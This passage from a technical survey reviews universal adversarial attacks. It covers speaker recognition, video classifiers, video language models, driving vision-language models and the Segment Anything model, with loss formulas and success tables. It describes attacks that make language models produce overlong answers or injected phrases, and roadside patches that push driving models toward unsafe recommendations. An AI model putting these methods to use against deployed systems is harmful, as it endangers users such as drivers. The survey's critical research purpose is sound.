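A generator can also produce any number of different patterns, so a defender who learned to recognise one would still face the others. When Li, Zhang and colleagues blended two random inputs in different proportions, each resulting pattern fooled SincNet on between 94.5% and 98.3% of recordings.

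Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, attacked an X-vector system with 109 enrolled speakers. For each speaker, they optimised a one-second noise pattern to make the system identify any of the other 108 as that target. They repeated the pattern to fit the length of each recording. The loss was the highest score among the other speakers minus the target's score, and the algorithm skipped training recordings that the system already assigned to the target.

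To prepare the noise for playback, they used room impulse responses. An impulse response is the series of echoes that a single click would leave at the microphone. Applying it to a recording adds a delayed, weaker copy of the sound for every echo. At each training step the algorithm picked one of 100 simulated responses, which is the averaging of Athalye and colleagues applied to rooms. The test used 20 other positions in the same simulated room:

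| Relative peak loudness | Digital success | Success in the simulated room |
|---|---|---|
| −18.8 dB | 99.95% | 90.2% |
| −23.3 dB | 98.4% | 86.2% |
| −34.0 dB | 83.8% | 78.3% |

Noise optimised without echo succeeded on only 1.3% of recordings in the simulated room, even at the loudest setting. That is about the rate expected if the system picked one of the 109 speakers at random.

This test used no loudspeaker. The simulation also gave the speech and the noise the same echoes, as if both came from one place, and started them at the same moment. Xie, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time, Robust and Adaptive Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, later adjusted the strength of the noise to each recording and reported about 90% success on both X-vector and d-vector, another speaker model. This adjustment makes the noise harder to hear, but the noise is then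 no longer identical for every recording.

### AdvPulse: a short sound that can start at any time

An attacker in the same room as the victim cannot know when the victim will start to speak. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore optimised a half-second sound δ that works at any point in the recording. With x for the speech, y for the chosen label and τ for the delay before the sound starts, it minimises

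$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[L\big(f(x+\mathrm{Shift}(\delta,\tau)),\,y\big)+\alpha\|\delta\|_2\Big]$$

At each training step, the algorithm picks a random delay, from zero up to the latest start at which the whole sound still fits into the recording. This is the same remedy as the shifted noise against video classifiers, except that the sound plays once instead of repeating.

Another loss term keeps the sound close to a snippet of birdsong, which people might mistake for a phone notification. To make the sound work when played aloud, Li, Wu and colleagues trained with measured room echoes and background noise, and kept the sound within frequencies that ordinary loudspeakers reproduce.

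They attacked an X-vector system with ten speakers and a small network that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop". In the digital test, they tried every delay in steps of a millisecond. In the rooms and the car, one loudspeaker played the speech and another played the adversarial sound at uncontrolled times:

| Setting | Speaker recognition | Speech commands |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 96.9% | 96.8% |
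| Office, first layout | 82.7% | 91.1% |
| Office, second layout | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| Flat | 92.9% | 86.7% |
| Car, engine off | 96% | 100% |
| Car, engine idling | 96% | 98% |
| Car, driving | 74% | 78% |

In another test, four people spoke commands into a phone while a laptop or loudspeaker played the sound. The attack failed in 3 of 240 attempts. Li, Wu and colleagues did not repeat this test with speaker recognition, because they lacked the training recordings needed to attack a live person's voice. The speaker-recognition results in a real room therefore come from recorded voices.

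In the rooms, the sound measured 50 to 55 decibels at ordinary playback volume, compared with about 60 for the speech. In a separate test with live commands, the attack succeeded 94% of the time at 50 decibels and 64% at 45, which is close to the background noise of a quiet room. With the volume fixed, the success rate fell from 100% at one metre to 62% at five. The paper's SNRs compare the sound with the birdsong it imitates, so they don't show how loud it is relative to the speech.

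AdvPulse is universal in a narrower sense than the noise of Xie and colleagues. One sound works on anything a given person says, but each pair of actual and target speaker needs its own sound, so ten speakers required 90 sounds. Each pair of commands also needs its own sound, so turning "yes" into "no" takes a different sound from turning "stop" into "no".

Li, Wu and colleagues also tried short sounds on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. One sound added over the word "kitchen" made it transcribe "kitchen lights off" as "unlock the door". The effect usually faded after two or three words, so a longer command needed two sounds. A speaker model does not have this limit, because its pooling layer lets a disturbance at any moment affect the final answer.

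### A live impostor and three checks

Banking apps often show the user a new text to read, then check that the words are correct, that the voice matches, and that the sound comes from a live person rather than a recording. An attack that corrupts the transcript fails the first check, and one that plays prerecorded audio may fail the last.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations*, had the impostor read the text aloud while a nearby laptop played the noise. They computed the noise from 15 recordings of the impostor, with full access to the verification model. They first optimised it until the similarity to the target speaker passed the threshold by a safe margin. They then reduced the noise at all frequencies while keeping the similarity above the threshold, so that a speech recogniser could still transcribe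 the words.

They tried it in a meeting room with the microphone 1.7 metres away. The figures are for two men, each posing as the other and reading 15 new sentences:

| Played beside the speaker | Accepted as the target | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 11.4% |
| Random noise with the same peak | 0% | 17.8% |
| Noise from the first stage only | 80% | 21.8% |
| Noise from both stages | 100% | 15.0% |

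The first stage resembles the method of Xie and colleagues, so this is also a rough test of their approach in a real room. The second stage improved both results, and the finished noise disturbed the transcript less than random noise did. The test was small, however, and the 100% applies only to the voice check. The replay detector accepted 67.7% of the attack recordings, compared with 37.7% of examples from earlier attacks that play a finished recording. The replay check alone would have stopped about a third of the attempts against a system that required all three checks.

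### DUAP: one pattern against the transcript and the speaker's identity

Zhang and colleagues tried to leave the transcript intact. *DUAP*, from January 2026, instead optimises a single noise pattern both to spoil the transcript and to make speaker recognition identify every voice as one chosen speaker.

The paper first asks whether the two goals get in each other's way. Write g_A for the gradient of the transcript loss and g_S for that of the identity loss. A small step of size η against their sum changes the transcript loss by about

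$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_A\|^2+g_A\cdot g_S\big)$$

The measured cosines between the two gradients cluster tightly around zero, so the gradients are nearly orthogonal and the second term almost disappears. To a first approximation, each loss falls as fast as it would if the attacker were optimising it alone. If the gradients pointed in opposite directions, the second term would cancel some of this progress.

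The paper takes this as evidence that the two kinds of model use largely separate features of speech. The measurement doesn't justify a conclusion that strong, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. With 16,000 samples, or one second of audio, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.008. The result does show no strong conflict, which is all the attack requires.

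For the identity part, the attacker uses three surrogates, ECAPA-TDNN, WavLM and ResNet34. Their losses have different scales, so in a plain sum the model with the largest loss would dominate. The attack therefore tracks the recent mean μ and standard deviation s of each model's loss L and uses

$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{L-\mu}{s}\Big)$$

Suppose one model's loss averages about 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's averages about 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Losses of 5 and 0.5 then both count as 1. A loss below the model's recent mean counts as zero, so only models with losses above their recent means affect the step.

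For the transcript part, the surrogate is a small Whisper model, and the loss pulls every transcript towards one chosen phrase. The paper doesn't report how often that phrase appeared. It counts an attack as successful if the character error rate (CER) reaches 0.5, much as Neekhara and colleagues did.

### Results on speaker models and commercial transcription

Earlier universal noise for speaker recognition transferred poorly between models. *Transferable universal adversarial perturbations against speaker recognition systems* (2024) reports only "a certain degree" of transfer. *DUAP* compares its noise with four earlier universal attacks. Two were made for speaker recognition, one by Xie and colleagues and the other in *Universal Adversarial Attack Against Speaker Recognition Models* by Hanina, Zolfi and colleagues (2024). The second was originally meant to stop systems from recognising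 any speaker, including people whose voices the attacker had never heard. The other two attacks, AdvDDoS (2023) and one by Zong and colleagues (2021), were made for speech recognition.

The first table gives the share of recordings that each model assigned to the chosen speaker, out of 81 enrolled. The last three models were not among DUAP's surrogates:

| Attack | ECAPA-TDNN | WavLM | ResNet34 | HuBERT | X-vector | i-vector |
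|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 73.4% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 0% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Hanina and colleagues | 99.0% | 4.8% | 21.3% | 4.3% | 16.5% | 30.9% |
| Zong and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvDDoS | 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 58.6% |
| DUAP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The second table gives the share of transcripts that each attack spoiled. The last three systems are commercial services:

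| Attack | Whisper | DeepSpeech2 | Tencent | Alibaba | iFlytek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| Hanina and colleagues | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Zong and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvDDoS | 92.0% | 100% | 18.0% | 54.4% | 37.3% |
| DUAP | 100% | 100% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 60.0% |

DUAP is the only one of the five that did well on both tasks. But the identity figures are for closed-set identification, where the chosen speaker only has to score higher than 80 others. A voice assistant that verifies its owner also requires the similarity to pass a threshold, and the paper doesn't report how often it would have.

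The tests also used only one target speaker, and some models seem prone to assigning any very noisy recording to that speaker. AdvDDoS contains no information about the target, yet i-vector assigned 58.6% of its recordings to that person. Without the identity loss, 25.9% of DUAP's recordings were still assigned to the target, compared with about 1% by chance. A test with many targets, like that of Xie and colleagues, would show how much of the success depends on this speaker.

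It is also odd to combine impersonating a speaker with garbling the words. *DUAP* argues that a voice-controlled device carries out a command only if the words are right and the speaker is authorised. If an attack passes the identity check but garbles the words, the device has no intended command to carry out, and someone who only wants to block commands doesn't need to impersonate anyone. The attack would be much more dangerous if it reliably produced the attacker's chosen phrase.

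### Whether the noise is hidden

*DUAP* describes its noise as imperceptible, and the loss includes a term meant to hide it. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. For every moment t and frequency f of a clean recording, a model of human hearing gives a threshold T below which added noise should be inaudible. The penalty adds up the excess, where |X_δ| is the strength of the noise:

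$$\sum_{t,f}\max\big(0,\ |X_\delta(t,f)|-T(t,f)\big)$$

The measured noise levels do not fit the description. The quality scores below come from a program that estimates how listeners would rate a recording, on a nominal scale from 1 to 5:

| Attack | SNR | Noise power relative to speech | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | −21.83 dB | about 150 times | 0.85 |
| AdvDDoS | −10.22 dB | about 10 times | 1.14 |
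| DUAP | −6.96 dB | about 5 times | 1.63 |
| Xie and colleagues | 11.89 dB | about 1/15 | 1.91 |
| Hanina and colleagues | 21.73 dB | about 1/150 | 2.89 |

Noise with five times the power of the speech is plainly audible, and a score of 1.63 is near the bottom of the scale. The two attacks made for speech recognition are even harsher than DUAP.

Such figures are possible with a masking penalty because the optimisation can still exceed the threshold wherever the gain in the other losses outweighs the penalty. At the chosen weight, it evidently did so nearly everywhere that mattered. Speech can only mask sounds weaker than itself, so if the noise had stayed below the threshold throughout, its total power would have been lower than that of the speech and the SNR would have been positive.

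The researchers' own comparison confirms that the penalty had very little effect. Without it, the SNR was −7.04 dB instead of −6.96 dB, a difference of less than 2% in noise power, and the quality score was 1.625 instead of 1.632. A heavier penalty improved the quality but made the attack much less successful against transcripts.

Masking is also poorly suited to hiding universal noise. The masking threshold changes with the speech, so it is high during a loud vowel and very low in a pause. Noise made for one recording can follow these changes, but a fixed pattern may coincide with a vowel in one recording and a pause in the next. At best, it can favour frequencies where speech is usually strong.

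Most of the noise power goes into corrupting the transcript. When the researchers removed the part of the loss that does this, the SNR rose to 3.3 dB, meaning the noise had about a tenth of its previous power, and 82.1% of recordings were still recognized as the target speaker. In the earlier results, too, changing the speaker's identity took much quieter noise than changing the text.

The noise level also makes the comparison of speaker models harder to interpret. DUAP's noise has about 77 times the power of Xie and colleagues' and about 740 times that of Hanina and colleagues'. When the noise is so much stronger than the voice, the embedding may describe mainly the noise, and a pattern that resembles the target speaker on three models may well do so on others. Zong and colleagues' far louder noise never led to the target, so loudness alone is not enough. But without a test at equal noise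 levels, it isn't clear how much of the transfer comes from the ensemble. *DUAP* also reports no comparison with random noise of equal power for the transcripts, and no test through a loudspeaker.

### Defences and voice privacy

Simple filters are a poor defence. Li, Wu and colleagues found that MP3 compression cut AdvPulse's success rate against speaker recognition from 98.9% to 26.3%, but also cut the system's accuracy on clean speech from 98.0% to 52.6%. Newer defences use separately trained programs. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) looks for attacks that reach the microphone through the air, and *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tries to clean a recording before the system compares voices.

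Some researchers use universal noise to protect speakers. Enkidu, a method compared in *RVCBench* (2026), computes a universal pattern for one person's voice so that cloning programs copy it badly. In *Novel Loss-Enhanced Universal Adversarial Patches for Sustainable Speaker Privacy* (2025), Karimov, Varlamov and colleagues sought a single pattern that would hide any speaker's identity. They repeated a 0.2-second pattern throughout each recording and trained it on 20-second clips so that it would not depend on the length of the speech. At an SNR of 19.2 dB, it made ECAPA-TDNN misidentify 75.7% of clips from speakers who were not in the training data, compared with 67.9% for the pattern of Hanina and colleagues at almost the same SNR.

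A privacy tool should leave the words intact, but the evidence conflicts on whether these patterns do. Using a Whisper model, Karimov and colleagues measured a WER of 52.6% with their own pattern and 73.2% with that of Hanina and colleagues. In *DUAP*'s test, the pattern of Hanina and colleagues spoiled none of the Whisper transcripts. The recordings may explain the difference, since one test used varied speech in several languages and the other used clean English audiobooks. Karimov and colleagues also give no WER for the unperturbed clips, so the noise may not have caused all of the errors they measured.

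Karimov and colleagues also found that the embeddings of a person's perturbed recordings moved away from the stored voice but stayed close to one another. Someone who collected several of these recordings might therefore still tell that they came from the same speaker, without knowing who it was.

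## 2022 to 2026: unseen video models and video language models

The circular, flickering and one-frame attacks on video classifiers all relied on full access to the target network. Someone who tampers with a surveillance stream often doesn't know which model analyses it, so they have to compute the noise on a surrogate model, and the noise must then transfer to the unknown one. Transfer is harder for video than for photographs because video networks differ in how they combine frames as well as in how they process each one.

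### Noise described by a few numbers

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, used procedural noise, a texture that graphics programs generate from a formula with a few settings, instead of optimising each pixel of the noise. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) had already found that such textures fool image classifiers. One pattern fooled VGG-19 on 86.7% of images and ResNet-50 on 77.4%.

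The attack, called U3D, adds time as a third dimension, so the texture changes smoothly from frame to frame. One version starts from Perlin noise p, a smooth random function. Up to a scale factor, the noise at position (x, y) in frame t is

$$\xi(x,y,t)=\sin\Big(2\pi\phi\sum_{\ell=0}^{\Lambda}p\Big(\frac{2^{\ell}x}{\lambda_x},\frac{2^{\ell}y}{\lambda_y},\frac{2^{\ell}t}{\lambda_t}\Big)\Big)$$

The three wavelengths λ set how quickly the texture changes across the frame, down the frame and over time. Each additional term in the sum adds detail half the size of the previous one, up to the limit Λ, and φ controls how finely the sine function divides the result into bands. These five numbers determine the whole clip. A second version, based on Gabor noise, needs only three numbers. By comparison, a 16-frame noise clip for C3D has about 600,000 separate values.

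The attacker looks for the settings s whose noise changes the surrogate's internal features the most. Leaving out a rescaling of the features, the search maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v,\tau}\Big[\sum_{d}\big\|f_d(v)-f_d\big(v+\mathrm{Shift}(\xi_s,\tau)\big)\big\|_2\Big]$$

where f_d is the output of layer d, v is a public video and τ is a random shift in time. The shifts serve the same purpose as in the circular attack. Xie and colleagues targeted features because these tend to transfer between networks better than a particular decision boundary does. With so few settings, they could use particle swarm optimisation. It tries many settings at once and moves each towards the best one it has found so far and the best one found by the whole group.

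They computed the noise on C3D with 500 videos from HMDB-51 and a budget of 8. The tests used UCF-101 and UCF Crime, a set of surveillance videos in which the model has to detect incidents such as accidents and shootings:

| Noise | C3D, UCF-101 | C3D, UCF Crime | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, UCF Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 5.3% | 9.1% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Procedural noise, random settings | 43.2% | 52.6% | 40.3% | 51.8% |
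| Circular noise of Li and colleagues | 80.2% | 83.6% | 54.4% | 45.8% |
| Perlin noise, optimised | 82.6% | 92.1% | 80.4% | 87.1% |
| Gabor noise, optimised | 85.4% | 93.4% | 82.9% | 90.2% |

Only the I3D columns test an architecture other than the surrogate's. On I3D, the circular noise, which was designed for C3D, did little better than procedural noise with random settings on UCF-101 and did worse on UCF Crime. The optimised textures lost only a few points. Random settings already fooled I3D on 40.3% of UCF-101 videos, so about half of the optimised textures' success comes from the type of texture, and uniform noise is too weak a control for this attack.

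In a wider test with five networks, 81.2% to 97.4% of the videos that fooled the surrogate also fooled another network. These rates exclude videos that did not fool the surrogate, so they are higher than the overall success rates would be. Starting the noise at ten different times lowered success by less than two percentage points. In a small live test, Xie and colleagues added the noise to a stream between a camera and a server. The attack succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts against action recognition and 49 of 50 against incident detection.

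The smooth changes also make the noise hard to notice. Students who compared pairs of videos reported a difference in 14 of 386 pairs with U3D noise, 7 of 354 identical pairs, and 304 of 356 pairs with circular noise. A detector that looks for frames inconsistent with the preceding motion separated circular noise from clean video almost perfectly, but did only slightly better than chance with U3D.

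Adversarial training worked better. Training C3D on universal noise reduced the success rate of the Perlin version on UCF-101 from 83.7% to 67.4%. Training on U3D noise reduced it to 42.7%, but also lowered accuracy on clean videos from 86.2% to 77.2%. The attackers did not recompute their noise for the defended networks, so these figures may overstate the protection.

### Video noise computed on still images

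U3D still needs a video model as its surrogate, but *Breaking Temporal Consistency* makes its noise clip, BTC-UAP, using only an ordinary image classifier and ImageNet photographs.

The method starts from the observation that neighbouring frames of a normal video look nearly the same to an image classifier. The noise is meant to make them look different. Let F(x) be the classifier's features for image x, and Sim the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For noise frame δₙ, the attacker minimises the sum of two losses:

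$$L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\mathrm{Sim}\big(F(x+\eta_k),\,F(x+\delta_n)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{temp}}=\sum_{j\in\{-2,-1,1,2\}}\mathrm{Sim}\big(F(x+\delta_n),\,F(x+\delta_{n+j})\big)$$

The first loss moves the features away from those of the original image. The small random noises η_k vary that image slightly, which reduces overfitting. The second loss compares copies of the same photograph with different noise frames added, as if they were successive frames of a video in which nothing moves. If the noise frames were identical, the four similarities would each be 1, the worst possible value. The loss therefore favours noise whose effect on the features changes from one frame to the next. The algorithm moves to the next noise frame after each photograph and returns to the first after the 32nd.

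Neither loss depends on the length of a clip or where it starts. The attacker repeats the 32 noise frames to cover a longer video. Shifting them by one to eight frames hardly changed the success rate, and even two alternating noise frames worked comparably well.

The test used six convolutional video networks and a budget of 16. The success rate is the share of perturbed videos that a network labels wrongly, which seems to include those it already got wrong, so the first row gives the error rate without an attack. The figures are averages over the six networks:

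| Method | Computed on | Kinetics-400 | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 28.6% | 9.6% |
| Standard gradient attack | SlowFast-101 (video) | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| Temporal Translation | SlowFast-101 (video) | 70.9% | 44.9% |
| Image-to-Video | ResNet-101 (images) | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| BTC-UAP | ResNet-101 (images) | 79.3% | 52.0% |

The second and third rows include attacks on SlowFast-101 itself, which raises their averages. Without that network, Temporal Translation averages 34.5% on UCF-101, compared with 55.0% for BTC-UAP. Noise from an image classifier transferred better than noise from a video network, probably because the video network's noise was fitted to one way of combining frames.

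The comparison is limited because Temporal Translation and Image-to-Video were originally methods for perturbing individual videos, and the BTC-UAP paper adapted them to universal noise. The paper did not test U3D. The average on Kinetics-400 also depended on the image classifier, falling to 73.4% with VGG16 and 64.8% with SqueezeNet. On both datasets, the noise left a substantial share of videos correctly labelled even at twice the budget of U3D.

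### What a video language model does to noise

A video language model answers questions about a video in text. It first selects a few frames. An image encoder converts each frame into features, and another component compresses them, for example by averaging neighbouring features. The language model then takes the compressed features and the question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, stopping when it produces an end marker. Video segmentation models, by contrast, carry a memory of an object from frame to frame.

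Frame selection disrupts noise that depends on the order of frames. A three-minute video at 30 frames per second has 5,400 frames. A model that samples 16 of them at equal intervals receives one about every 11 seconds, so noise designed to make adjacent frames differ no longer works as planned. Models also select frames in different ways, and the attacker may not know which method a model uses. Adding the same pattern to every frame avoids both problems.

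Averaging features weakens noise whose effects differ from place to place. If noise shifts each of four features by the same distance but in unrelated directions, their average shifts by only about half that distance, whereas shifts in the same direction are not weakened. An attacker therefore needs noise whose effect is consistent, or so strong that enough of it remains after averaging.

### A patch that produces overlong answers

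Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIDDoS* that compression filters out faint noise, so they use a visible patch instead. The patch is the same for every video and stays in the same place in every frame, usually the bottom right corner. It is meant to make the model write far more than the question requires, which takes time and computing power. The delay matters in a car that needs an immediate "yes" or "no" on whether the driver should take over.

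The attacker has full access to the model and optimises the patch on a set of public videos. The main part of the loss rewards a long, repetitive text, with extra weight on its first tokens. Another part penalises starting with "yes", "no" or the end marker. The last part discourages stopping during the first K tokens:

$$L_{\text{stop}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}-\log\big(1-p_k(\text{end})\big)$$

Here p_k(end) is the probability of the end marker at step k, so the loss is high when the model is likely to stop early.

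The tests covered three open models and three datasets. BDDX and D²-City contain driving videos, and VideoSimpleQA contains general questions, reworded so that they need only a yes or no. Answers could have at most 512 tokens:

| Dataset | Model | Tokens, normal | Tokens, patch | Delay, normal | Delay, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDDX | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 28.4 | 333.5 | 1.12 s | 9.38 s |
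| BDDX | Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0 | 394.6 | 0.16 s | 15.57 s |
| BDDX | Video-LLaVA-7B | 2.0 | 411.5 | 0.38 s | 11.47 s |
| D²-City | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 3.0 | 163.8 | 0.70 s | 4.90 s |
| D²-City | Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0 | 254.8 | 0.73 s | 10.66 s |
| D²-City | Video-LLaVA-7B | 2.0 | 233.6 | 0.38 s | 6.64 s |
| VideoSimpleQA | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 89.4 | 352.2 | 2.72 s | 9.69 s |
| VideoSimpleQA | Qwen3-VL-4B | 29.0 | 169.6 | 1.22 s | 6.86 s |
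| VideoSimpleQA | Video-LLaVA-7B | 30.7 | 462.6 | 1.05 s | 12.67 s |

The largest increase in length was 205-fold, from two tokens to 411. The paper also reports a more than 15-fold increase in delay, but 15 seems to be the number of seconds added for Qwen3-VL on BDDX, where the delay rose from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, a factor of nearly 100. The exact multiples are unreliable because other tests of the same model on the same dataset gave averages of 173 and 487 tokens with the patch.

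Noise limited by a perturbation budget had almost no effect, leaving Qwen3-VL's answers on BDDX at two tokens. Two earlier attacks designed for still images produced answers of only 2.4 and 5.2 tokens. These results fit the dilution argument but don't prove it, because the patch can change its pixels by any amount and is therefore also much stronger than the noise. It is also unclear whether the noise in the two-token test covered the whole frame or only the area of the patch.

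The patch works on new videos if they resemble the training videos. A patch trained on BDDX made LLaVA-NeXT-Video produce 487 tokens on D²-City but only 63 on VideoSimpleQA, where the model's normal answers averaged 89 tokens in the main test. Tang and colleagues tested each patch only on the model used to compute it.

In a car, delays can accumulate because the system finishes one answer before it starts the next. If a question is asked every 2 seconds and each answer takes 10 seconds, the first answer arrives 10 seconds after its question, the second 18 and the third 26. In a simulation with a driving stream, such delays exceeded the time a driver needs to take over. A system that needs only a yes or no could remove most of the delay by capping its answers at a few tokens, but the answers could still be wrong.

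### Small losses on commercial models

Faint noise can affect the language model's answers to some extent. *CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator to worsen video language models' answers. The attacker trains the generator only once, but it computes a new perturbation for every frame, so the attack is not universal. The surrogate was a small InternVL-2.5 model, and the perturbation budget was 16.

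They also tested the single universal pattern from *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed on CLIP encoders, by adding it to every frame. On a benchmark of questions about videos, GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 1.88 to 1.70 with the generator, which computes noise separately for each frame, and to 1.71 with the fixed pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 1.59 to 1.39 with the generator and to 1.44 with the fixed pattern. Across these two commercial models and five open ones, the fixed pattern lowered scores by an average of 0.13 points, about four fifths of the generator's 0.16.

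Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 22.8% over the best rival attack on each model, measured by the drop in the model's score. The two commercial models, neither of which is still current, lost only about 10% to 13% of their scores. Some questions are also hard to disrupt because the model can answer them without the video. In one example, the perturbed model mistook a Mercedes for a Fiat but still explained correctly what a non-Newtonian fluid is.

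### Roadside patches and driving models

Some driving models use a language model to describe the scene and recommend an action. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) attacked three such models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in a simulator. They put patches on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard. At the crossing, the attack succeeded in a frame if the model recommended accelerating or keeping its speed instead of braking.

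They optimised each patch using only the model's answers, in about 6,000 queries. The loss measured how closely an answer's meaning matched a chosen unsafe sentence. Three patches were computed on one model each, and a universal patch on all three. The single-model rows below are for the crossing, and the paper does not name the scenario for the last row:

| Patch computed on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
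|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| All three | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

The universal patch was optimised on every model in the test, so its results don't measure transfer to unseen models. The single-model patches did transfer, succeeding in 58.3% to 72.1% of frames on the other two models, so the large differences between the models' designs gave little protection. The LeapVAD patch did slightly better everywhere than the universal patch, so computing a patch on all three models brought no visible advantage.

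Fernandez and colleagues emphasise transfer rates of 73% to 91%. These are a patch's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the model it was optimised for, not shares of frames. "Universal" here means across models rather than scenes, because they optimised and tested the patches in the same two scenarios. Each result comes from five simulated drives. The control drives had no patch, and a control with an ordinary advertisement would have shown how much of the effect comes from the adversarial pattern.

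### Disrupting an answer and choosing its content

A driving model can recommend only a few actions, so an attacker can describe the desired one in many ways. Making a model write specific content is much harder. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured this difference on still images, with a budget of 16. They optimised an image to make several models write a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in response to many questions. A pretrained network then converted the image into faint noise, which they added to seven photographs and screenshots.

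They compared 6,615 pairs of answers, with and without the noise. The wording changed noticeably in 66.4% of pairs, and a language model used as a judge rated the change as substantial in 46.6%. Only 50 answers, or 0.76%, contained anything related to the chosen content, and two, both for the web-address target, contained the exact phrase. In the example they describe, the picture was a screenshot of computer code, and the model was asked to extract all its text.

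This attack would look very effective if any changed answer counted as a success, but its success rate would be close to zero if the answer had to contain the chosen phrase. The low rate applies to this method, which may have lost much of the phrase in the conversion to faint noise, even though the models tested were also the ones used to optimise the image. The test did not include random noise of equal strength for comparison, so ordinary sensitivity to noise may explain some of the changed wording.

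One of the four models, BLIP-2, accounted for a third of the pairs and never changed its answer, while the other three changed almost all of theirs. One possible cause, Liu and Lao suggest, is that BLIP-2 filters out the noise when it compresses each image into 32 tokens. Such filtering can't be a general defence, because the fixed pattern from *X-Transfer Attacks* badly damaged BLIP-2's captions at a smaller perturbation budget.

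## 2023 to 2026: universal attacks on the Segment Anything models

Meta released the Segment Anything Model (SAM) in 2023. The user clicks on a point or draws a box in an image, and SAM outlines the object there without naming it. The fixed-class segmenters that researchers attacked from 2017 onwards had one correct map for each image, but SAM's correct output also depends on the prompt (a click, a box or, in the newest version, a phrase), which the attacker does not know. A universal perturbation therefore has to work across prompts as well as images.

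SAM's image encoder turns the picture into features, its prompt encoder does the same for the user's click or box, and a small decoder combines the two into a score for every pixel. Pixels with a score above zero form the mask, the region that SAM returns as the object. The image encoder runs without the prompt, so the image features are the same for every prompt. This helps the attacker, because noise that corrupts those features badly enough should spoil the mask whatever the prompt.

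### DarkSAM against the first model

In *DarkSAM*, the attacker has SAM's public weights but none of the user's images or prompts. The attack uses 100 images to compute one pattern with a perturbation budget of 10. For each image, it picks ten random prompts and merges the resulting masks into one map that covers most of the objects. In tests with 1 to 100 prompts per image, ten worked best, possibly because more random points add mostly redundant information.

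The first part of the loss acts on the pixel scores. With F for the pixels inside the merged objects, B for the rest and fᵢ for the score of pixel i, it is, up to scaling,

$$\sum_{i\in F}(f_i+1)^2+\sum_{i\in B}(f_i-1)^2$$

An object pixel with a score of 3 adds 16 to this loss, and one with a score of −1 adds nothing, so the noise pushes the scores of object pixels below zero, which removes them from the mask. The second sum pushes the scores of background pixels up. If both parts succeeded completely, the mask would flip to cover the background instead of vanishing. The masks in the published examples were almost empty, but a flipped mask would also have an IoU near zero, so the two outcomes can't be told apart from the IoU values below.

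The second part of the loss uses a wavelet transform to split the image into fine detail, such as texture, and coarse structure, such as outlines and shading. It rewards changes to the fine detail and penalises changes to the coarse structure, because earlier research had found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape. Song and colleagues did the opposite when attacking fixed-class networks, rewarding broad, gradual changes.

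The table gives SAM's mIoU on 2,000 test images from each of four datasets. ADE20K contains varied indoor and outdoor scenes, and SA-1B is SAM's own training data. Each figure under attack is an average over four patterns, one computed from each dataset:

| Test images | Points, no attack | Points, attack | Boxes, no attack | Boxes, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 65.4% | 2.9% | 74.6% | 10.1% |
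| COCO | 62.8% | 6.9% | 79.0% | 16.9% |
| Cityscapes | 50.7% | 0.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% |
| SA-1B | 77.2% | 7.6% | 89.4% | 11.3% |

Patterns computed from Cityscapes, which shows only streets, transferred worst to other kinds of images. The paper reports no test with random noise, but five earlier attacks that the researchers adapted to SAM lowered its mIoU by at most 13.2 percentage points at the same perturbation budget, so a perturbation of this size is not enough by itself to disable the model.

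In these tests, the attacker used the same type of prompt as the user. Noise computed with box prompts also worked well against point prompts, lowering mIoU by an average of 54.6 percentage points, compared with 59.6 for noise computed with point prompts. Noise computed with point prompts was much less effective against box prompts, lowering mIoU by 37.2 percentage points, compared with 66.5 for noise computed with box prompts.

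A box prompt gives the model more information than a point prompt because it specifies the object's position and size. It may also limit how far the score can fall. A model that filled in the whole box without using the image would have an IoU equal to the share of the box that the object covers, which can easily be more than half for a compact object.

### Why the attack failed on SAM 2

Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024), in *SAM 2*, extended the model to video. The user marks an object, usually in the first frame, and SAM 2 follows it through the rest. It processes each frame in four steps:

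1. The image encoder computes the frame's features.
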